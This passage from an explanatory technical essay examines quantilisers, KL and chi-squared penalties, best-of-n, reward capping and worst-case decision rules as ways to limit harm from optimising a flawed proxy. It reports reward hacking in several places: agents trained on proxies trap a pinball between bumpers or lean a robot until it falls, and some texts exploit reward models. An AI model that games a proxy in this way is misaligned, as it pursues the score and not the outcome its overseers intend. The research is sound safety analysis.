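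Everitt and colleagues derive a similar rule from a limit on how many options the proxy gets wrong. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most m of the n states have a wrong reward, and that good states are plentiful enough that, for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. Their agent picks at random among the states that score at least δ = 1 − √(m/n), and stays there. If one state in a hundred is wrong, the cut-off is 0.9. At least ten states pass it and at most one of those is wrong, so the agent averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 25 states are wrong, the cut-off falls to 0.5 and the guarantee to 0.25. The argument doesn't use a mean hidden cost, but it requires that true rewards never fall below 0, which rules out a hidden loss of 10.

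### When the proxy can also underrate

So far the proxy has only overrated. Carey also proved which rule has the best guarantee when it can underrate.

Suppose that hidden gains never exceed G. Adding G to every hidden cost, as before, leaves a proxy that only overrates, with a mean hidden cost of at most k + G. The expected cost under Q is then at most (k + G)/q, and taking G off again gives

E_Q[c] ≤ k/q + G(1 − q)/q.

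Carey proves that no rule has a better guarantee than the best quantiliser here, but the extra term can lower that guarantee substantially. With the hundred plans and q = 0.5, the term equals G, so a G of 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 0.555 to 0.455. Imitation has q = 1, so the term is zero and its guarantee stays at 0.405. The quantiliser with q = 0.5 loses its advantage over imitation when G reaches 0.15. Once G reaches 0.4, no quantiliser has a better guarantee than imitation.

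If hidden losses can't exceed B but hidden gains have no limit, the maximiser guarantees at least the highest score minus B, and imitation guarantees E_D[U] − k. No rule can guarantee more than the larger of these. For any lottery S, let λ be its lowest density ratio relative to D, and z the option where that occurs. Following S is then equivalent to following D with probability λ and otherwise following some lottery S′ that never picks z. The adversary gives every option except z the full hidden loss B, and gives z whatever hidden gain brings the mean hidden loss under D down to k. The rule then averages E_D[U] − k when it follows D, and gets at most the highest score minus B when it follows S′. Its overall average therefore can't exceed the larger guarantee. Carey states the theorem more strongly, as though no rule could exceed either guarantee. That can't be right when the two differ,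 and his proof supports only the weaker version.

A quantiliser that excludes any option has λ = 0, so it guarantees only E_Q[U] − B, which is never better than the maximiser's guarantee. If B = 0.5 for the hundred plans, the maximiser guarantees 0.5, imitation 0.405, and a quantiliser with q = 0.5 only 0.255. If she also knew that the proxy never underrates, the quantiliser's guarantee would return to 0.555 and beat both. The quantiliser's guarantee is therefore low because hidden gains might be large and might lie among the low-scoring options it never picks, not because of the limit on losses.

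This can easily happen. Suppose half of a factory's jobs are production runs that each cause hidden wear worth 10, and the other half are maintenance jobs that each prevent hidden damage worth 10. The mean hidden cost is zero, and the factory has run well for years. The production runs fill the top half when jobs are ranked by profit, so a quantiliser with q = 0.5 never does maintenance and incurs a hidden cost of 10 on every job. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions under D tend to be very good or very bad.

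If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other lottery picks some option more often than D does and another less often, so a hidden cost on the first and a hidden gain on the second can cancel under D but not under that lottery, as in the earlier example with two options. This is true even when the selection is very mild. Suppose a quantiliser drops only the lowest of the hundred plans. If that plan has a hidden gain of M and plan fifty has a hidden cost of M, the expected hidden cost is zero under imitation but M/99 under the quantiliser, and M has no limit.

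The weakest point in the case for quantilisers is that large hidden gains are hard to rule out for a task with wide and long-lasting effects. Their guarantee is easiest to defend for narrow tasks, where the main danger is a harm that nobody listed.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested the rule on three computer games in which the true utility was known. He collected recordings of people playing, ranked them by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those. The plotted results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds. He compared these agents with a network that imitated all the recordings, and with an agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward, here the proxy.

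Mountain Car and Video Pinball used the proxies described earlier, which reward the car for being far to the right and the player for a high game score. In the third game, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forwards and stay up for as long as possible. The proxy was the robot's average forward lean at the ankle.

| Game | Recordings | What the agent trained on the proxy did | Quantilisers compared with imitation |
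|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | stayed on the right-hand hill | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | leaned forward and fell over | much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | trapped the ball between the bumpers | somewhat worse |

The quantilisers got higher true utility than the agent trained on the proxy in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore overstated, since imitation is one of the baselines. The wins over proxy training are also less impressive than they look. Carey chose Video Pinball because players already knew the bumper trick, so the agent trained on the proxy could be expected to fail there.

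Video Pinball is the only one of the three games in which the proxy errs only by overrating, so it is the only one where a quantiliser has a guarantee. Carey expected the quantiliser to do best there, but it did somewhat worse than imitation. It did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee because the proxy's error has no limit in either direction.

Failed selection partly explains the Video Pinball result. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the agents' proxy scores rose as q fell, as expected. In Video Pinball they showed no clear trend, so networks trained on higher-scoring recordings did not reliably score higher. The guarantee is E_Q[U] − k/q, so if E_Q[U] does not rise, lowering q weakens the guarantee.

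Carey also points out that the theorems concern the exact lottery Q, which his agents only approximated. He had a sample of recordings instead of D, and a network that imitated recordings imperfectly. The top 1% of the sample is about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which may be why such a small q helped only in Hopper, though Carey did not test this. An imperfect imitator can also behave in ways that no player ever did, and this behaviour lies outside D, where k gives no protection. Replaying a recording exactly would limit the density ratio, but a fixed sequence of moves would be little use in a game that starts differently each time.

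Quantilisation seems to have worked in Hopper because greater forward lean correlated with better performance in the human recordings. The recordings with the most lean therefore also showed better hopping, and the network that imitated them improved. The agent trained on the proxy leaned far beyond anything that worked and fell over. Carey concludes that quantilisers may be useful in practice well beyond the cases where they have a guarantee, for instance when the proxy is close to the true utility.

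## Penalising distance from the base distribution

A quantiliser puts a firm limit on how much likelier any option can become. Developers of language models mostly use softer rules. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores more highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. An option here is a whole text, U is the reward model's score, and D is the distribution of texts that the language model wrote before this training.

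A penalty needs a measure of distance. Let S be any lottery, and write ρ(a) for the density ratio S(a)/D(a). One measure is the highest density ratio, which the last section used. Two others are averages:

- *Chi-squared divergence* is E_D[ρ²] − 1, which equals E_S[ρ] − 1. It therefore depends on the average density ratio of the options that S picks.
- *KL divergence* is E_S[log ρ], the average of the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

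Imitation has a highest ratio of 1, and its chi-squared and KL are both zero. If the highest ratio is R, chi-squared is at most R − 1 and KL is at most log R. A small chi-squared or KL doesn't guarantee a small R, because both are averages and can stay small even when one option's ratio is very large.

### The KL penalty and the exponential tilt

RLHF normally uses KL. The decision-maker looks for the lottery S that maximises

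E_S[U] − KL(S‖D)/b,

where a larger b means a weaker penalty and so stronger selection. To solve this, define a new lottery

T(a) = D(a) × exp(bU(a))/Z, with Z = E_D[exp(bU)],

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives bU(a) = log(T(a)/D(a)) + log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

(log Z − KL(S‖T))/b.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is S = T. T is called the *exponential tilt* of D. Every option that D can produce keeps some probability, and each extra point of score multiplies an option's density ratio by exp(b).

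The multiplication makes the tilt's choices change abruptly as b increases. Suppose one option in a million scores 1 and all the others score 0. The tilt picks the high-scoring option about 1% of the time at b = 9.2 and about 99% of the time at b = 18.4.

Nobody can compute the tilt exactly for a language model, because Z is an average over every text the model could write. RLHF approximates the tilt by training the model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute that takes little computation, called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of texts and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are uniform under D, the KL of best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of a tilt with the same average score.

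### The chi-squared penalty

Suppose instead that she maximises

E_S[U] − (β/2) × chi-squared(S‖D).

Moving a little probability onto option a raises the penalty at a rate of βρ(a). At the optimum, no such move can help, so U(a) − βρ(a) must be the same number, τ, for every option that the lottery uses. Options scoring below τ get nothing. Therefore

ρ(a) = (U(a) − τ)/β if U(a) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

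with τ set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The density ratio now rises linearly with the score and can't exceed 1 + (range of U)/β. If the scores span ten times β, that limit is 11, whereas a tilt with b = 1/β could reach exp(10), about 22,000. With the hundred plans from earlier and β = 0.505, τ is 0, so the rule draws each plan in proportion to its score.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but it still limits the distance from D. Setting m = 1 in the earlier bound for keeping the best m of n draws gives a density ratio of at most n, so best-of-n has the same guarantee on hidden cost as a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

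The two rules use this limit differently. If scores are continuous, an option that outscores a share u of D beats the other n − 1 draws with probability u^(n−1), so its density ratio is n × u^(n−1). For best-of-10, this ratio is 10 for the top-scoring option, 3.9 at the ninetieth percentile and 0.02 at the median. Best-of-10 picks an option from outside the top tenth 35% of the time, while the quantiliser with q = 0.1 never does.

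Averaging over u gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Researchers long treated the KL formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound. The true KL can be much lower, for instance when D produces one text 90% of the time and most of the n draws are identical. Mroueh proves the KL bound under weaker assumptions and adds the chi-squared bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

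### What each distance limits

Suppose D causes some harm once in a million draws. A rule raises this to once in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. Its distances from D are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) | 0.08 |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 − 1 | 100 |
| Highest density ratio | 0.01/0.000001 | 10,000 |

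A quantiliser with q = 0.92 has the same KL of 0.08, and it makes the harm at most 1.09 times as likely. So a small KL doesn't show that a rule is safe against rare harms. Best-of-10 has a much larger KL of 1.40, yet it can raise the probability of this harm only to one in 100,000. Another rule with the same KL as best-of-10 could raise it to about 13%.

Each distance measure protects against hidden costs under a different assumption. If the density ratio is at most R, the argument used for quantilisers gives E_S[c] ≤ Rk for every non-negative cost c whose mean under the base distribution is at most k. This bound requires no other assumption about the cost.

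Chi-squared needs the variance. The quantity ρ − 1 averages zero under D, so

E_S[c] − E_D[c] = E_D[(ρ − 1)(c − E_D[c])].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of ρ − 1 is chi-squared, and that of c − E_D[c] is the variance of the hidden cost. Writing σ_c for the standard deviation of the hidden cost under D gives

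E_S[c] ≤ k + σ_c × √chi-squared.

The bound also holds when the cost can be negative, so it covers cases where hidden gains can be large and quantilisers otherwise have no guarantee. In the factory from the last section, where hidden costs and gains of 10 cancelled out, k is 0 and σ_c is 10. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 has a chi-squared of 1. The bound is then 10, exactly what the quantiliser loses by never doing maintenance, so someone who knew the variance could have foreseen the danger.

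However, σ_c is harder to learn than k. A firm can work out the average cost of its plans from its total losses, but not how much that cost varies. One rare disaster can also make the variance so large that the bound is useless. If the top plan of the hundred causes a loss of 10, σ_c is about 1, and the bound for a quantiliser with q = 0.5 is 1.1, although the true expected cost is 0.2. By the same inequality, selection can raise the average score by at most σ_U × √chi-squared, where σ_U is the standard deviation of the scores. A guarantee based on the variance can therefore favour selection only if σ_c is smaller than σ_U. Here σ_U is 0.29, so a decision-maker who relied on this guarantee alone would imitate D.

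KL requires more still. Substituting c for U and any positive t for b in the derivation of the tilt gives

E_S[c] ≤ (KL(S‖D) + log E_D[exp(tc)])/t.

This is useful only if the average of exp(tc) is finite for some t, which is where light tails come in. If the cost's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives

E_S[c] ≤ E_D[c] + σ × √(2KL).

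Mroueh proves the same inequality for the score and uses it to explain why, in experiments, the proxy score has risen roughly with the square root of KL. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality limits the gain from best-of-10 to 1.67, and the actual gain is 1.54. When the tails meet the inequality's assumption, the bound is fairly tight, and a better training method can't exceed it.

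### Which rule is best

The table compares four rules when scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under D.

| Rule | Average score | KL | Chi-squared | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 4.26 | 10 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.30 | 9.00 | 10 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.0089 | 0.956 | 2.21 | 9.00 | 15 |
| Exponential tilt, b = 27.2 | 0.963 | 2.30 | 12.6 | 27.2 |

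The quantiliser scores higher than best-of-10 at the same maximum density ratio. The tilt scores higher than the quantiliser at the same KL, and the chi-squared penalty scores higher than the quantiliser at the same chi-squared. The quantiliser, the tilt and the chi-squared penalty each do best by their own distance because each maximises U under that distance. If all four rules had to keep the density ratio at 10 or below, the quantiliser would average 0.950, the chi-squared penalty 0.933, best-of-10 0.909 and the tilt 0.900.

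A plot of score against KL therefore can't show which rule is safer, although papers on language models often compare methods that way. The tilt necessarily wins such a comparison. The choice of rule should depend on what the decision-maker knows about the hidden harm. If she knows only its mean and that it is never negative, she should limit the density ratio.

Quantilisers and best-of-n depend only on the ranking of the options, while the two penalties depend on the size of each score. The next table applies four rules to the hundred plans, with each rule's strength set to give the top plan a probability of about 2%. In the last column, a fault in the scoring has raised the top plan's score from 1 to 11, but its true utility is still −9.

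| Rule | Average score | True utility if the top plan hides a loss of 10 | True utility if its score is also 10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, b = 1.6 | 0.633 | 0.434 | −9.00 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.505 | 0.670 | 0.472 | −1.39 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.672 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.555 | 0.555 |

The top plan was already first in the ranking, so the fault doesn't affect the quantiliser or best-of-2. The chi-squared rule now picks that plan 22% of the time, and the tilt picks it almost always. The KL penalty still applies to the tilt, but the ten extra points far outweigh it.

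### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under D, then for any target M and any ε above 0, there is a lottery with an average score above M and a KL below ε. A positive limit on KL, however small, therefore puts no limit on the average score.

The proof raises the total probability of the options that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Their scores exceed t, so this adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the probability under D of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

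In the earlier example, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. It therefore has a one in a billion chance of exceeding 1,000, and errors above 1,000 average 1,500. Raising that chance to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average error and gives a KL divergence of 0.15. If the threshold is a million instead, raising the chance to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

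Chi-squared does give a limit here. The error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound any lottery that adds 15 to the average error has a chi-squared of at least 300. If the error had a tail of 1/x², its variance would be infinite and chi-squared would give no limit either. A cap on the density ratio would still give one, because it requires only a finite mean.

If the tails are light, a limit on KL does limit the average score, and the average returns to that of D as the KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues also extend the result about heavy tails to language models that generate text one token at a time. If the true utility has light tails and the proxy's error has heavy ones, some lotteries very close to D in KL have an arbitrarily high proxy score but a true utility no better than D's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" is a strong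 word, since the result shows only that the selection gains nothing. A large loss requires something more, such as the top-scoring plan that is worth −9.

Training wouldn't necessarily find such lotteries. With a heavy-tailed score, Z is infinite for every positive b, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think that KL and the score would probably both keep growing, in which case true utility might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL. Within that limit, a lottery can raise the score further through rare, extreme errors than through quality, so they expect quality to fall back to D's level.

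There is also a positive theorem for the case where the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit. The tilt then raises expected true utility without limit as the penalty weakens. Since U = V + c, the factor exp(bU) splits into exp(bV) × exp(bc), and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Tilting by the proxy therefore raises expected V as much as tilting by V itself. The tails have to be lighter than every exponential, which is slightly more than the theorem's wording suggests. If the error falls off only like exp(−x), the tilted distribution does not exist once b reaches 1.

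A quantiliser can fail in the same way as a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove parallel results for a rule that samples from D conditional on U exceeding a threshold, which is a form of quantiliser. Suppose again that the error is independent of V. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected true utility returns to D's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected true utility grows without limit.

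Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error again exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Drawing from roughly the top tenth by score gives an average V of about 1.3. Drawing from the top thousandth gives 0.3, and drawing from the top 1 in 27,000 gives only 0.1, because by then nearly every high score is a large error attached to an ordinary option. The cap on the density ratio still bounds the expected hidden harm, but it can't make a heavy-tailed proxy informative about the best options.

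Whether real proxies have such errors is an empirical question. The reward model scores that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous set. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores, since random samples give little information about extremes. The best string they found was so improbable under the language model that outputting it 1% of the time would have meant a KL of 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A quantiliser with that KL would draw from the top 1/630,000 of D. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so worse ones may exist.

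These measurements are puzzling because light-tailed, independent errors should make strong selection safe, yet in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) true quality fell once the KL grew large. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and that texts that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad. If so, the current success of RLHF is partly due to something other than its KL penalty.

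### Capping the proxy

A proxy can be bounded. If all its scores lie within a range of width B, then Z is at least exp(b × lowest score), so the tilt's density ratio never exceeds exp(bB). The tilt then has the same kind of guarantee as a quantiliser, with exp(bB) in place of 1/q. Replacing U by the smaller of U and a cap can only help with overrating, because it lowers some hidden costs and raises none. In the table above, capping all scores at 1 would undo the fault and return the tilt from −9 to 0.434.

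The guarantee weakens as b grows. If bB is 2, no option becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If bB is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. The tilt comes close to this limit when one rare option scores at the cap and nearly everything else scores at the bottom. If such an option had a base probability of one in a million, the tilt would raise it to about 2%.

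A stronger remedy is to replace each score by its percentile under D before tilting. The new scores are uniform, so the highest density ratio is b/(1 − exp(−b)), which is about 10 when b is 10. This ratio grows roughly in proportion to b instead of exponentially. However, using percentiles discards any real information in the size of the scores.

Capping also loses information, which can make the proxy wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose returns really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

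Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which scores between 0 and B serve a user best under a KL penalty. In their example, a language model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. With b = 1, tilting by those values produces the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because the penalty keeps the model close to its base distribution. Scores of 0 and 3 would produce it 69% of the time.

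They prove that the best bounded score has two levels: answers above a threshold get B, and answers below it get 0. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting lottery. This resembles a quantiliser, but answers below the threshold keep some probability. For example, if scores are uniform and exp(bB) is 10, the threshold and the average value are both 0.76, and answers above the threshold become 3.2 times as likely. Tilting by the original scores, stretched to the same range, gives an average of 0.68, while a quantiliser with a density ratio of 3.2 gives 0.84.

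Wang and colleagues tested their method and plain capping on a language model with eight billion parameters. They used two existing techniques, ARGS and controlled decoding, which use a reward model to steer the language model's word choices during generation. The figures are average rewards on one set of prompts, on which the unsteered model scored 2.95.

| Score used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
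|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smoothed two-level | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Capping made almost no difference to one technique and removed nearly all the benefit of the other. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of distinctions among good answers. But the rewards in the table come from the reward model that steered the text, so they measure U, and a cap that prevented exploitation of U might well lower them. The paper reports separately that bounding the reward reduces exploitation. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 judged the two-level method better or tied about two-thirds of the time, so it won outright less often than that. These comparisons were with uncapped and rescaled scores, not plain capping, and the value of a simple cap for true utility remains open.

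### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change the penalty and leave the scores alone. They start from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on human comparisons without building a reward model first. DPO relies on a property of the tilt. For any two answers x and y,

log ρ(x) − log ρ(y) = b × (U(x) − U(y)),

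because Z cancels. The model's own density ratios therefore imply a score for each answer, and DPO adjusts the model until the implied scores fit the comparisons.

Their method, *chi-squared preference optimisation*, replaces log ρ in this formula with ρ + log ρ, which corresponds to combining a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. This changes one line of code. The effect is largest on answers with very high implied scores. An answer with log ρ = 10 is about 22,000 times likelier than under D, but one with ρ + log ρ = 10 is only about 8 times likelier.

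The guarantee limits how many comparisons chi-squared preference optimisation needs to learn a model nearly as good as some target lottery. That number grows with the target's average density ratio, 1 + chi-squared. Methods without this protection can need enough data to cover every lottery the model might learn, including lotteries far from D. The new method can therefore do nearly as well as any target that the data covers well, and it never does much worse than D. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe it as the first practical, general-purpose method of its kind with a proof of robustness.

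The proof assumes that people's choices follow a single hidden score, with higher-scoring answers winning more often, and the theorem treats that score as the true utility. The same paper proves that no method can have a guarantee of this form when preferences don't fit any such score. The method protects against errors from having too few comparisons. If the people making the comparisons consistently prefer confident wrong answers, more data will only reinforce the mistake, and the penalty limits the damage just as it would for any other proxy.

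*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies a chi-squared penalty without training. Its algorithm draws a batch of answers from D, uses their scores to estimate τ, and then goes through them, accepting each with probability proportional to (U − τ)/β. The number of draws it needs grows roughly with (range of U)/β. Sampling from the tilt in the same way can take exponentially many draws.

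Their analysis assumes a known limit, ε², on the proxy's average squared error under D. Best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its expected error is at most ε√n, and they construct cases where the loss grows at about that rate. Even with the best n, the shortfall from a well-covered target can be of order ε^(2/3). The chi-squared rule achieves order ε, which no rule can improve on. If ε is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Achieving this requires choosing β based on ε and the target's density ratios, and she may know neither.

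In the experiments, the chi-squared rule and best-of-n chose among thousands of answers to questions in mathematics and chemistry. The table shows some results for one language model, Phi-3-Mini, as percentage gains in accuracy over D. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

| Questions | Reward model | Chi-squared rule | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
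| School mathematics | Gemma (2 billion) | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| School mathematics | Llama (3 billion) | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 |
| School mathematics | Armo (7 billion) | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Advanced mathematics | Armo (7 billion) | 26.7 ± 4.0 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

The chi-squared rule had a higher average than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons for this model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. It clearly helped with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than not selecting. The comparison gave the chi-squared rule an advantage, because that rule used the best β for each task while n stayed at 8,192. A smaller n might have avoided much of the loss, since best-of-n with the weakest reward model improved at first as n grew and then got worse.

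Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the advantage looked smaller than it would on other tasks. Every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. They expect a larger gap where quality varies by degrees, as with the soundness of a proof, but they leave testing this to future work.

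## Worst-case rules

The case for quantilisers rests on comparing lotteries by the worst hidden harm that fits what the decision-maker knows. Statisticians and economists have developed several worst-case rules of this kind for decisions where nobody can give reliable probabilities. These rules differ in what they treat as uncertain and in what the user must supply.

Suppose there are three options and two *states*, meaning ways the world might be. In one state the proxy is right about every option, and in the other it is wrong. The table gives each option's true utility in each state.

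| Option | Proxy right | Proxy wrong | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −90 | −90 | 93 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

A maximiser takes A, which has the highest score.

### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin* judges each option by its worst case:

choose a to maximise the minimum of V(a, s) over all states s.

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The user lists the possible states and the value of each option in each state, but gives no probabilities. For example, the rule prefers an option C that is worth 3 in every state to any option that is worth less than 3 in some state. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory by treating Nature as a hostile opponent.

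In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treats a state as a probability distribution, and the user knows only a class of distributions that contains the true one. For example, an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. Each decision rule has an expected loss for each possible share, and the inspector uses the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald thought this reasonable when there is no prior or the experimenter doesn't know it.

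*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one for the same state:

regret(a, s) = (highest V in state s) − V(a, s),

and takes the option whose greatest regret is smallest. If the proxy is right, A is best, so B has a regret of 4 and C a regret of 7. If the proxy is wrong, C is best, and B has a regret of only 1. The rule therefore picks B. It needs the same information as maximin, but the user also has to be careful about which options she lists, because the best option in each state sets the standard for the others.

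The rule comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), although Savage gave Wald much of the credit. He thought the rule acceptable when the greatest regret it allows is small compared with the regret possible under serious alternatives, and he expected easily obtained evidence to make this common. In his example, Peter is certain that 55% of an electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. They must agree on one bet about the result. If they toss a coin, each man thinks they have an even chance of losing. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks the chance of losing is about 0.0008, even though the sample will not change either man's mind.

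Neither rule uses probabilities, but each rule's choice has the highest expected value for some range of them. If the proxy is wrong with probability p, options A, B and C are worth 10 − 100p, 6 − 4p and 3 on average. A is best when p is below 1/24, or about 4.2%, B is best from there up to 75%, and C is best above 75%. So the maximin choice, C, is best only if the proxy is probably wrong, while the minimax regret choice, B, is best for a wide range of probabilities.

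### Sets of probabilities

A decision-maker may be unable to name p but still be sure that it is no more than 20%. *Maxmin expected utility* uses a set of priors, M, and chooses a to maximise

the minimum of E_P[V(a)] over every P in M.

If p can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, the guaranteed averages are −10 for A, 5.2 for B and 3 for C, so the rule picks B. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when M contains only one prior, and the same as maximin when M contains every prior. The user has to supply M and the value of each option in each state.

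Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* derives the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Two of these conditions distinguish it from similar rules. Under *certainty-independence*, mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure outcome doesn't change which is preferred. Under *uncertainty aversion*, tossing a coin between two equally good options is never worse than taking either. Anyone whose preferences meet these and a few standard conditions behaves as though she had a set of priors and judged each option by the prior least favourable to it. The theorem doesn't specify which priors the set should contain.

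*Distributionally robust optimisation* usually builds the set around an estimate. The user supplies an estimated distribution P̂, a measure of distance and a radius r, and the rule maximises

the minimum of E_P[V(a)] over every P within distance r of P̂.

Suppose the proxy was wrong in two of a hundred comparable decisions. If the chance of error, p, is taken to be 2%, A is the better choice, worth 8 on average against 5.92 for B. With chi-squared as the distance and a radius r of 0.04, the set contains every p up to 4.8%, which is two standard errors above the estimate. The worst-case average over this set is 5.20 for A and 5.81 for B, so the rule picks B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the last section gives the same figure for A. Its estimated average is 8 and its standard deviation is 14, so subtracting √r times the standard deviation gives 8 − 0.2 × 14 = 5.20. The distance here limits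 how far the true p can be from the decision-maker's estimate, whereas in the last section it limited how far her lottery could move from D.

This protects her from chance variation in the record, but not from a harm missing from it. If the proxy had never been wrong in the hundred decisions, the estimate would be zero, and so would p in every distribution within a finite chi-squared distance. The rule would then pick A. She also needs a reason to think the next decision resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if she now selects more strongly by U than before.

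### Starting from a target

Other rules ask what result the user needs and then look for the option that can tolerate the largest error while still achieving it. Yakov Ben-Haim developed the best-known version, *info-gap* decision theory. The user supplies an estimate û, a measure of distance from it and a target T. The robustness of an option is

the largest h for which V(a, u) ≥ T for every u within h of û,

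and the rule takes the most robust option. She doesn't have to say how large the error could be.

In the example, the estimated chance that the proxy is wrong is 2%. If she needs an average of 5, A achieves it as long as the true chance is at most 5%, B achieves it up to 25%, and C never does, so B is the most robust. With a target of 7, only A can succeed. With a target of 3, C succeeds however likely the proxy is to be wrong. As the target falls, the rule switches from A to B at about 5.83, so the target matters as much here as the set of priors does in maxmin expected utility.

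*Robust satisficing* means setting a target and choosing the option that meets it under the widest range of conditions. Conservation biologists have applied it to the spruce budworm, a forest pest, and to the endangered orange-bellied parrot. *Robust decision-making*, which researchers associated with the RAND Corporation developed, often uses targets more loosely. Analysts simulate a strategy in many possible futures, mark those where it misses the target, and use statistical methods to find what the failures have in common. They then revise the strategy and repeat. The user supplies the simulation, the range of futures and a measure of success. The method suits complicated problems with many possible strategies, such as planning a region's water supply, where a list of the conditions that cause failure may be more useful than a ranking of strategies.

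### The quantiliser as a maximin lottery

In Jessica Taylor's account of quantilisers, the uncertain state is the true utility function itself. Let 𝒱 contain every V that never exceeds U on any option and falls short of U by at most k on average under D. Taylor looks for the lottery S that maximises

the minimum of E_S[V] over every V in 𝒱.

By the earlier argument about an adversary, this minimum is E_S[U] − Rk, where R is the highest density ratio in S, and the best lottery for a fixed R is the quantiliser with q = 1/R. The problem therefore reduces to a choice of q:

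maximise E_Q[U] − k/q.

So the maximin lottery is a quantiliser, and the calculation also gives its q. *When to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with the same interpretation of the theorems, that they give the best available lower bound on V.

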